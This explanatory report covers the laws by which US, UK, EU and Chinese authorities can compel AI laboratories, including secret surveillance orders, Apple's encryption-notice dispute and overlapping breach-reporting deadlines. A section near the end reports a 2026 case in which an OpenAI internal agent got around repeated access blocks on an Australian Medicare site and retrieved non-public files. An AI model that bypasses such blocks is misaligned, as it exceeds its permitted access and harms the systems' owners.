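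An AI company that works for the Pentagon may have to use ML-KEM alone on some systems. It can still run the required connection inside a second one that uses a hybrid, just as it can add its own layer of encryption when using classified encryption equipment.

Comparing independent implementations can reveal programming errors. If two teams implement the same algorithm and their programs give different answers to the same test, at least one program is wrong. But in 2023 and 2024, researchers showed that several implementations of ML-KEM's predecessor took slightly different amounts of time depending on the secret key, which could let an attacker work out the key. Their answers were correct, so comparing them would not have exposed this flaw. The laboratory's engineers therefore also have to measure timing.

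Certification cannot replace these tests. The government certified OpenSSL's version of Dual_EC_DRBG even though it crashed whenever anybody tried to use it. OpenSSL's developers learned about the bug only after Snowden's disclosures, which suggests that none of their users had turned the generator on.

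## What a government can compel a laboratory to do in secret

A laboratory can test an agency's advice on encryption and ignore it if it is bad, but it cannot ignore a valid legal order, even if it has avoided working with its government. Both sides of the debate about relying on agencies often overlook this and assume that a laboratory can keep its own government out by staying away from it.

Compelled assistance is help, data or product changes that a government can legally order a company to provide. The main powers to compel it apply whether or not the company works with an agency. The table describes five of these powers.

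| Power | Who issues the order | What it can demand | May the company speak about it? | How the company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA section 702 (US) | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, after a secret court approves the programme | Communications of foreigners abroad, stored or live, and help in collecting them | Only in rough totals | In the same secret court |
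| National security letter (US) | The FBI, without a judge | Basic account and billing records | Usually not, until the FBI lifts the ban | In an ordinary federal court |
| Warrant for stored data, as extended by the CLOUD Act (US) | A judge | Messages and records, wherever the company keeps them | Yes, unless a judge forbids it | By asking the court to cancel or narrow it |
| Defense Production Act (US) | The president, or a department he authorises | Priority for government orders; information about an industry | Usually, unless the order is classified | By appealing to the department, then a court |
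| Technical capability notice (UK) | The Home Secretary, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Building or keeping the ability to carry out surveillance warrants | Not without permission | By asking for a review or complaining to a tribunal |

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a separate warrant for each person. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify what kinds of intelligence they want, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certifications and the rules for choosing targets. The government then sends directives to companies. It typically gives a company identifiers, such as email addresses, and the company hands over the messages linked to them, including those from Americans who wrote to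 the targets.

The government can send a directive to any "electronic communication service provider". Even before 2024, that term included businesses that store or process data for the public, so it probably included a laboratory with a public chatbot. The government would most plausibly demand a foreign official's conversations with the chatbot. The law is poorly suited to demanding model weights, because they are not a target's communications.

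In April 2024 Congress widened the legal definition of a communications provider to include any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and some community facilities. The change followed court rulings that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside the old definition. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to that type of company, but a later administration could drop the promise.

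Many laboratories rent space or computers in other companies' data centres. A data-centre company that received a secret directive could not tell the laboratory, so the government could collect the laboratory's customer data without sending the laboratory an order. The laboratory's best protection would be to encrypt the data with keys that the data-centre company does not hold.

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June, after postponing the original expiry date of April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The collection continues under a March court ruling that authorised it until March 2027. Two senators complained in October that the government was still hiding that ruling, in which the court reportedly objected to tools that let analysts search Americans' messages without keeping the records the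 law requires. A company that hands over data therefore depends on rules that neither it nor its customers can read in full.

According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, said in November that the lapse of Section 702 had not greatly reduced collection, but he wanted Congress to renew the law soon so that internet companies would not refuse to comply. A laboratory that received its first directive after 12 June might argue that the government no longer had the power to issue it. No public ruling has settled this, and a company that wrongly refused to comply could face heavy fines.

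No public ruling applies section 702 to an AI developer. This is weak evidence that the section has never been applied to one, because the court publishes few of its decisions.

### Letters and warrants

A national security letter is much narrower. The FBI can use one to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records if it certifies that they are relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying. It cannot use one to get the contents of messages, so it should not be able to get prompts this way. The FBI can forbid the company to mention the letter, and if the company objects, the government has to persuade a judge to keep the ban in place. A federal appeals court upheld these rules in 2017.

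In an ordinary criminal case, investigators normally need a warrant to get the contents of messages. The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland by requiring companies to hand over data they control even if it is in another country. A laboratory therefore cannot put customers' chats beyond American law just by storing them in Europe. The act also lets the United States make agreements that allow foreign governments to send orders directly to American companies. Britain has had such an agreement since October 2022, though its agencies may not use it to target Americans.

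Warrants are the only power in the table that investigators are publicly known to have used on an AI laboratory. In October 2025 Forbes described what it called the first known warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify a man who ran child abuse websites and had told an undercover agent about two of his prompts. In the warrant, the agents asked OpenAI who had written them.

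Courts can also make a laboratory keep data it would have deleted. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats, including ones that users had erased. The newspaper's lawyers obtained the order in public, without help from an intelligence agency, and the obligation lasted until September.

### Yahoo fought in secret, and Lavabit closed

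In 2007 the government sent Yahoo secret directives under the law that preceded section 702. Yahoo refused to obey, arguing that collecting its users' messages without individual warrants violated the Constitution. The surveillance court ruled against it in April 2008, and the government asked for a fine of $250,000 a day if Yahoo still refused. Yahoo began handing over data while its appeal was pending, and it lost the appeal that August.

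The appeal court published its opinion in January 2009 with Yahoo's name removed. In 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, the public learned that the company was Yahoo, and the government released about 1,500 pages of the case the following year. Yahoo was able to contest the order, but it could not tell its customers about the challenge for five years.

A later episode at Yahoo was worse for security. Reuters reported in October 2016 that the company had secretly built software the year before to search all incoming email for characters that American intelligence officials specified. Yahoo's security staff found the program and at first thought hackers had installed it. According to Reuters, the security chief, Alex Stamos, resigned and told colleagues that a programming flaw could have let hackers read stored messages. Yahoo called the report misleading, and there is still no full public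 account of the order. If Reuters was right, executives complied with a secret demand without consulting the people who could have made the software safer. A laboratory should decide in advance which of its security engineers would help carry out such an order.

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service with around 400,000 users, including Snowden. In 2013 the FBI wanted to know whom one user was writing to and when. It demanded Lavabit's private TLS key, which protected the traffic of every user. The owner, Ladar Levison, offered to write software that would collect only the data about that user, but prosecutors rejected the offer. He then supplied the key on paper in tiny type. After a judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, he handed over a usable copy and shut the service down.

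An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because Levison had not raised his best arguments at the proper time. It did not decide whether the government may demand a key that protects every user in order to watch one person. American law is also unclear about whether the government can make a company change its product. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI got an order telling Apple to write software that would weaken an iPhone's protections, but dropped the case when it found another way into the phone. A judge in New York refused a similar request. A laboratory that received such an order would have serious arguments against it, but no settled law to rely on.

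### Could the Defense Production Act reach the weights?

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make a company accept orders that serve national defence and fill them before its other orders. Someone who deliberately disobeys can go to prison for up to a year.

Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the law a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. On 22 October 2026 President Trump used a different part of it, on financial incentives, to support oil production (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). In February the Pentagon had threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute about military use of its models.

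President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies training models with more than 10^26 operations report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the act allowed this requirement.

If the government ordered a laboratory to supply ordinary access to a model it already sells, the laboratory could dispute little except perhaps the terms. It could much more easily challenge an order for the weights themselves, or for a version without safeguards, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Government lawyers could reply that the act is broader than these rules and also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. No court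 has applied the act's priority powers to an AI developer, so nobody knows how one would rule.

### Britain can require a company to stay able to help

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or keep the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. The notice can also require the company to remove encryption that the company applied, but it does not itself require the company to hand over anyone's data. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve that decision. The company may not reveal the notice without permission, even if it is based abroad.

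A company that objects can ask the Home Secretary to review the notice. She makes the final decision after consulting a judicial commissioner and a board of technical experts, but she needs a commissioner's approval to keep the notice. The company can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases about surveillance.

Parliament strengthened these powers in 2024:

- While a review is going on, the company must not make changes that would reduce its existing ability to help.
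- The Home Secretary can separately order a company to tell her before it makes certain changes to its services, which could include adding stronger encryption.
- The act now reaches more companies within multinational groups, so a parent company abroad has more difficulty arguing that only its British subsidiary must obey.

The notices apply to telecommunications operators, which include not just telephone companies but also services that help people create, manage or store messages sent over a network. A public chatbot probably falls within this definition, although no British court has publicly said so. The greatest risk would be to a chat service designed so that even the laboratory's own staff could not read customers' prompts, because the Home Secretary might order the laboratory to keep a way of reading them.

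### Apple's encrypted backups

Apple's dispute with the British government is the best public example of such a notice. Apple normally keeps the keys to customers' iCloud backups and photos, so it can decrypt them when it receives a legal order. In 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps most of the keys only on customers' devices, so neither Apple nor a hacker who breaks into its servers can read the data those keys protect.

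In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to keep a way into this data. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users. It did not say why, and The Record explained that if a notice was the reason, Apple would have broken the law by saying so. Apple does not seem to have built a backdoor. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the feature in Britain.

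A court filing in August 2025 indicated that the notice originally covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, expressed "grave concern", and President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about in China. The British government reportedly withdrew the notice and gave Apple a second one that covered only British users, as *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) recounts.

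Apple had gone to the tribunal in early 2025. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case secret and leave the hearing off the public list. In April the two judges, Singh and Johnson, refused to hide the basic facts of who was suing whom and why. By then the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had brought their own case. For a time the tribunal planned to hear the arguments in public on "assumed facts", according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard*. The lawyers would have argued about a widely reported notice without anyone confirming that it existed. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case after the government withdrew the first notice.

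Freedom of information requests did not help either. In February 2026, Britain's information regulator upheld the Home Office's refusal to say whether it held anything about the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

A company can be excluded from part of the hearing in its own case. Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026, this time about the British notice, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. The tribunal held a three-part hearing on 17 September. One part was public, another excluded the campaign groups, and the third excluded Apple as well, so a barrister appointed by the tribunal argued on behalf of the absent parties.

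On 19 November, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the government's argument that confirmation would damage national security (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, explains that it did so partly because it inferred that officials had authorised briefings to the press, and because the government had let Apple brief American officials. But the tribunal accepted that publishing the whole notice would be harmful. It also wrote two further judgments that it could not publish.

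The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear the dispute in the first half of 2027. Apple questions whether the act lets ministers control which security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than necessary. The government says that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The argument has some merit, because before 2022 Apple could decrypt every British customer's backup. But on this reasoning a company that once had access to its customers' data might never be allowed to give up that access, even to protect them from foreign spies.

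The public may never get an answer because, as Martin notes, the government can withdraw or settle a case to avoid confirming a secret. It has already withdrawn one notice. In late November, British users still could not turn the feature on. Those who already had it will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had not set a deadline.

Apple exposed itself to this notice by offering a popular service in Britain and trying to stop holding the encryption keys, not by taking security advice from GCHQ. It had advantages that few AI laboratories have, including enormous wealth, White House support, and press reports that made the dispute public. A small laboratory might receive a similar notice and comply without anyone outside finding out.

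### How far the powers reach inside a laboratory

The next table gives the most natural reading of each law as applied to four things a laboratory holds or controls. No published court ruling has tested these powers on an AI developer, except for warrants for customers' data.

| Power | Prompts and answers | Account records | Model weights | Changing a security feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Yes, for foreigners abroad | Yes, for the same people | Unlikely | Unclear |
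| National security letter | No | A few basic ones | No | No |
| Warrant for stored data | Yes | Yes | Not under this law | Unclear; courts have disagreed |
| Defense Production Act | Unlikely | Unlikely | Disputed | Disputed |
| Technical capability notice | Only with a separate warrant | Only with separate authorisation | Unlikely | Yes |

These powers are harder to use for weights than for a laboratory's other assets, because most of the powers concern customers' communications. But other laws might apply. A judge can issue an ordinary search warrant for a company's own files if they are evidence of a crime. British agencies can also get a warrant to hack into equipment for communications or "any other information", and they can require telecommunications operators to help. A government that urgently wanted the weights would probably find a law it could try to use, and a laboratory would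 want to contest the demand before handing over a copy.

### Is it safe to share threat data?

A laboratory that wants to help the government voluntarily faces the opposite problem, because it may need legal protection for the information it shares. Suppose it finds a hacker's tools on its network and sends the details to an agency. A customer could sue if the details included their data, a regulator might treat the report as an admission of poor security, and a competitor might request a copy under freedom of information law.

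Under the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a company that follows the act's procedures is protected from lawsuits for sharing threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking a malicious address. Agencies cannot release this material under freedom of information law or use it to punish the company for the lawful activity it describes. Sharing it with another company does not by itself breach antitrust law. In return, the company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

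The act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. It originally ran until September 2025 and then lapsed twice, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). President Trump signed the latest extension on 2 September as part of a temporary budget, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If the act lapses again, information that companies shared while it was in force should stay protected.

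The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the cyber information-sharing act through 2035, and 35 business associations support the extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long renewal to include a provision on free speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports. Industry groups wrote in July that without the act, the whole of Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find, would be at risk.

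A laboratory's legal protection depends partly on which agency receives its report. The act generally protects companies that share threat data with agencies such as the NSA and CISA, as ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* says, but the protection against lawsuits mostly applies to reports sent through the Department of Homeland Security's system, which CISA runs. Congress also barred the Defense Department, including the NSA, from hosting any alternative system. A laboratory that emails the NSA directly may therefore have less protection than one that sends the same file to CISA, which is another reason to use CISA as an intermediary.

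The act covers a description of an attacker's methods, but almost certainly not a map of the data centre or a copy of an unreleased model. A laboratory that shared either of those with an agency would need a contract to limit how the agency used it. An agency that receives a threat report under the act can still ask for a warrant or issue a directive if another law allows it.

### What cooperation adds

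A laboratory that keeps agencies away can still receive any of these orders, and an agency may not need an order to get its data. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, citing Snowden's documents, that the NSA and GCHQ had copied data from Google and Yahoo without their agreement as it travelled between each company's data centres overseas. Both companies responded by encrypting the links.

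Cooperation also does not remove every legal barrier. If an AI laboratory counts as a communications or storage provider, American law generally forbids it from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers' messages. The law makes exceptions, such as for emergencies and cases where the customer agrees, but not for laboratories that cooperate with the NSA. Reading an agency's warnings, or sending CISA a list of malicious addresses, adds almost nothing to what the government can already demand.

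Closer cooperation with a government cyber agency can help officials a good deal in writing secret orders, because it shows them what the laboratory has. A government team that has tested the laboratory's network knows how long the laboratory keeps prompts, which server holds the keys and which engineer could extract them. Without that knowledge, officials might ask for something the laboratory does not have, or ask so vaguely that a judge refuses. The laboratory could reduce the risk of its test results being used this way by having the testers promise in writing not to share them with investigators, although such a promise would not necessarily bind another agency.

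Cooperation can also weaken a laboratory's legal case for refusing a government demand. A laboratory that has never supplied a model without safeguards can argue that it does not provide such a product, but this argument is weaker once it regularly supplies one to an agency for testing. A testing agreement should therefore say that the laboratory is lending a research version for a limited purpose, not offering a service, though a court might not accept the distinction.

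The same problem is more serious in Britain. If a laboratory voluntarily built a way for the NCSC to inspect its traffic, the Home Secretary could later issue a notice requiring it to keep that access available for surveillance warrants. This would be easier to justify than a demand for something new, because the laboratory would already have shown that it was technically possible. If the laboratory asked for a review, it could not remove the access while it waited.

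A laboratory whose lawyers regularly deal with an agency's officials might be able to negotiate a broad demand down to a narrow one, as Levison tried to do too late. But the lawyers could build that relationship without the laboratory giving the agency access to its network.

A laboratory worried about its own government would therefore do more good by limiting the data and access it holds than by refusing a cyber agency's help. It can delete prompts sooner, let customers hold their own encryption keys, and avoid building permanent access for anyone. It should make these changes early, because a court can order it to preserve data, and a British government notice can stop it from giving up access it still has.

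## Laboratories that answer to several governments

A laboratory can give its own government less to demand by holding less data. But the largest laboratories answer to several governments at once, and an American company can come under foreign law in several ways:

- Staff in a London office work under British law, and British police can search the building.
- A state that hosts a data centre controls its permits and electricity, and can send officers through the door.
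- The EU applies several of its laws to any company with customers there, even one without a European office.
- A stock market listing creates duties to investors. A company listed in New York must disclose a serious breach within four business days of deciding that it is material.

Foreign data centres raise the hardest security questions. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a very large one in Abu Dhabi. Someone who can enter the building and give orders to its local staff has big advantages over a hacker in another country. A laboratory can use attestation to detect an altered machine and refuse to send it weights, but it is very hard to protect a chip from a state that can keep it for months.

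Help from one state's agency can also alarm another state. If the NSA placed a sensor in a Gulf data centre, the host government might suspect the NSA of monitoring local network traffic. If the host's security service guarded the building instead, the US government would want to know what the guards could access.

### China's two-day rule

Some governments also require companies to tell them about flaws, and China's rule is the strictest. Since September 2021, companies that sell software or network equipment in China have had to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, even if nobody is exploiting them.

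Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, traced where the reports can go next:

1. The industry ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team.
2. CNCERT/CC runs a database of flaws and gives partner organisations access, supposedly so that they can protect their customers.
3. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another partner is a military contractor connected to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer.

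This is good evidence that the spies can see the reports, but it does not show that they have used one in an attack. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, and it thought the rule was a likely reason, though it had less than a year of data. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that a separate database, which the ministry runs itself, had published serious flaws late, probably while the ministry's hackers were using them.

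Companies that comply do not seem to get much in return. One foreign firm told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its products but did not receive reports of flaws that others had found in them. It also heard less from Chinese researchers than before.

The rule clearly covers Chinese AI laboratories that sell software, and it may cover almost any company operating in China. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the two-day deadline also applies to "network operators", and the law firm Garrigues explains in *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products* that most companies fall into that category. The duty also seems to include flaws in other companies' products. In 2021 an Alibaba engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, to the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership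 with Alibaba's cloud business because the business had not told the ministry about the flaw.

An American laboratory that does no business in China has no such duty, but its suppliers may. If the laboratory reports a flaw to a router company that sells in China, the company has two days to tell the ministry. Anthropic may have the same problem when its models find flaws in software that Chinese companies maintain.

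Microsoft has changed its practice for this reason. It used to give security firms, including at least a dozen Chinese ones, details of flaws at least 24 hours before releasing the patches, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). In July 2025, after investigating whether a leak had led to attacks on its SharePoint software, it limited this access for firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). A laboratory that shares flaws with partners before a fix exists could set the same limit.

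### Europe's rule for flaws that attackers are using

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has an even shorter deadline but covers far fewer flaws. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw in their products once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. In China the duty begins when a company discovers the flaw, as The Tribune's *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment* points out. A flaw found in good-faith research or testing is generally exempt in Europe, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

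The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. The reports go through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to a national response team, which forwards them to the teams in other countries where the product is sold. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that ENISA normally receives its copy at the same time.

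In 2023, while the law was still a draft, more than 50 security experts signed a letter opposing this duty. They warned that it would give dozens of government agencies access to a real-time database of unpatched software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn*. The EFF, a civil-liberties group, also signed and argued that governments might add the flaws to their own hacking tools.

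The final law partly addresses the concerns in the letter. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a national team can delay passing on a report if it has justified security grounds. But the manufacturer still has to report a flaw before it has a fix. At least one attacker is already exploiting each flaw in the reporting system, so these flaws are worth less to a spy agency than ones that nobody else has found. They could still be very useful against targets that the first attacker ignored. The EU has therefore created a smaller and shorter-lived stock of flaws than China has, but a foreign service would still have good reason to try to steal it.

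Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* explains that the act covers apps and other software on the European market, along with remote processing that a product needs to work, but generally not standalone cloud services. A laboratory's phone app and downloadable coding tool are probably covered, while a chatbot used only in a browser probably isn't. The servers behind the phone app may also be covered because the app needs them to work. A company that fails to report can face a fine of €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

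### The AI Act and the Commission's questions

The EU's AI Act covers the weights more directly. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be capable of creating risks across society. Its developer must test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model and the equipment it runs on from cyberattacks. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights under an open licence.

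In late August 2026, a few weeks after the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, it asked some developers of the most advanced models to describe their security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it mainly wanted to know how they stopped "humans or AI" from stealing a model (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators had. Companies can be fined for ignoring repeated requests, and fined up to 3% of their annual turnover for breaking the act's rules.

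It is unclear how many companies received the security questions. The news site Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. But Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, linked that number to separate questions about copyright.

The Commission does not run a spy agency, so a laboratory has less reason to fear that it will exploit the answers. But a detailed account of how a laboratory guards its weights would help a thief, and there would now be a copy in Brussels as well as at the laboratory. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a frontier model if given access to one, its spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

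A voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives companies five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights. The act requires only that they report serious incidents "without undue delay".

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a laboratory's best model and the laboratory would not have to tell the state. Larger developers must, however, publish how they protect unreleased weights.

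New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it may also not cover a theft in which nobody is hurt. Federal law still imposes no general duty to report. A proposed rule would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report serious incidents, but it is not final and might not cover AI laboratories.

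### One intrusion, several deadlines

Suppose a company has its head office in California, researchers in London and a data centre in the Gulf. At 9 a.m. on a Monday its security staff discover an intruder who got in through an unpatched flaw in another firm's remote-access software. The intruder used a London researcher's account, read some customers' chats and copied part of a model's weights from the Gulf site.

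The company sells its products in Europe through an Irish subsidiary. It is not listed on a stock exchange, has no Pentagon contract and does no business in China. The table gives a plausible reading of its duties, without the extra time that some laws allow for weekends.

| Whom it could tell | Must it? | By when |
|---|---|---|
| The maker of the remote-access software | Only if a contract says so, but nobody else can fix the flaw | As soon as possible |
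| Data-protection regulators in Britain and Ireland | Yes, unless the breach is unlikely to harm the people whose data leaked | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, if it signed the code; the act alone is less clear | Saturday, under the code |
| An EU response team, through ENISA's website | Only if the breach severely affects its own app or other product | Tuesday, 9 a.m., then Thursday |
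| California's Office of Emergency Services | No, unless somebody is hurt or another trigger applies | 15 days, if required |
| The Gulf state or the data centre's operator | Depends on the country, the licence and the contract | Possibly within hours |
| The FBI, CISA or Britain's NCSC | No general duty | Whenever it chooses |

If the company were listed in New York, it would also have to tell investors once it judged that the breach was material. From January, it would have to check New York's law too.

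The quickest useful step is to warn the software's maker, but the information may then reach more people than the company wants. Once the maker knows that attackers are exploiting its product, it must send a warning in Europe by Tuesday if it sells there. If it also sells in China, it should report to the industry ministry by Wednesday. If the intruder works for the Ministry of State Security, that report could reveal that a victim has noticed. The company cannot prevent this without leaving everyone exposed to the flaw. Before warning the maker, however, it can make sure that the intruder no longer has access to the weights, and it can leave its own name and the details of the theft out of the warning.

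A second conflict arises if the FBI wants to watch the intruder for a week before anybody acts. American rules let a listed company delay its public notice if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. An FBI request does not pause European reporting deadlines. The company can report to the regulators in confidence and explain why it has not told the public, but each report increases the number of people who could leak the news.

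The Gulf site is more awkward because the operator's contract may require prompt notice of an intrusion, even though the intruder may have had help from the operator's staff or the host state's own intelligence service. The company should have negotiated a right to delay notice while it investigates the site's staff. The American agencies it works with may not be able to help it explain the delay. If the NSA tells the company's cleared employees who the intruder is, those employees may not be allowed to tell their colleagues in London or the Gulf.

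The company could also overestimate how much American law protects it. The act that protects companies from lawsuits when they share threat data applies in American courts, but it does not excuse a late report to an Irish regulator.

An engineering office in Shanghai would make all of this worse. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* notes that China's rules also prohibit disclosing flaws to foreign entities. The rules make an exception for the product's maker, but engineers in Shanghai who told CISA about an unpublished flaw in somebody else's software might be breaking the law. Under separate rules, companies that provide services in China must report serious cybersecurity incidents within one to four hours, depending on the type of company (Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*).

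### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In a real case from 2026, the intrusion came from the laboratory. OpenAI had assigned an internal AI agent to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June, American time, the agent got around repeated blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

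OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, at an address meant for tips from the public. The events that followed come from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges by date:

- Staff saw the email on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
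- On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and took the site offline.
- The ASD contacted OpenAI the next day and later helped to arrange a call with its security team in San Francisco.
- The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI told the government that it had needed time to validate and investigate the facts (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Albanese also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols were not good enough (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

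For about 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. For the other 29, it knew but did not tell the Australians. A contact at the ASD would have saved most of the five days that Services Australia then took to confirm the flaw and alert the agency. It would have shortened the 29-day delay only if OpenAI had been willing to call before finishing its investigation. The case is a strong argument for a laboratory to keep an up-to-date list of whom to call in each country, but a weak one for letting an agency into its network.

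Each side also had its own reasons for secrecy. OpenAI had put incidents affecting other organisations on what it called a "Slow Track" for publication. Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A ministerial briefing described the breach as low impact and without regulatory implications. Within days the government was investigating whether anyone had committed a crime, so a laboratory cannot rely on an agency's first reaction to judge how much legal trouble it is in.

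### Is an ally's advice a second opinion?

A laboratory with staff in several countries could ask a second government to check the first government's advice. For most American laboratories the obvious choices are Britain and Australia, but both belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, Canada and New Zealand, and the members' cyber agencies often issue warnings together. Lawfare describes one such joint advisory, on how quickly attackers exploit zero-days. A warning signed by all five countries may therefore rest on one agency's discovery, which the other four trusted.

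Suppose two agencies both know about a flaw, and each has a 50% chance of leaving it out of its advice. If they decide independently, there is a 25% chance that both leave it out. If one received the flaw from the other and promised to keep it secret, they will make the same choice, so the chance stays at 50% and a second opinion would add nothing. This is quite possible, because GCHQ has an exemption for flaws that a partner has already reviewed.

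The NCSC and the ASD can still catch ordinary mistakes, and they may know about attacks that the NSA has missed. On subjects where an agency might deliberately slant its advice, such as encryption, a laboratory would learn more from France's ANSSI or Germany's BSI, because neither agency spies. But France and Germany exchange intelligence with the United States, so their advice isn't fully independent either.

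Britain's AI Security Institute can offer a good second opinion on models. By May 2026 it had tested Claude Mythos Preview directly, while the EU's institutions were still discussing access with Anthropic. The EU expects to be able to evaluate the cyber abilities of advanced models itself in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. Model tests by the institute or the EU would not show whether a laboratory's network was safe.

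### Can a laboratory choose its government?

An established laboratory has little practical choice about its home country. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a model to every destination and to all foreign nationals, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Read literally, such an order could stop a laboratory's own British researchers from using the model, whether they worked in London or San Francisco. Moving its head office abroad would not end America's influence over a company that still depended on American chips, investors and customers.

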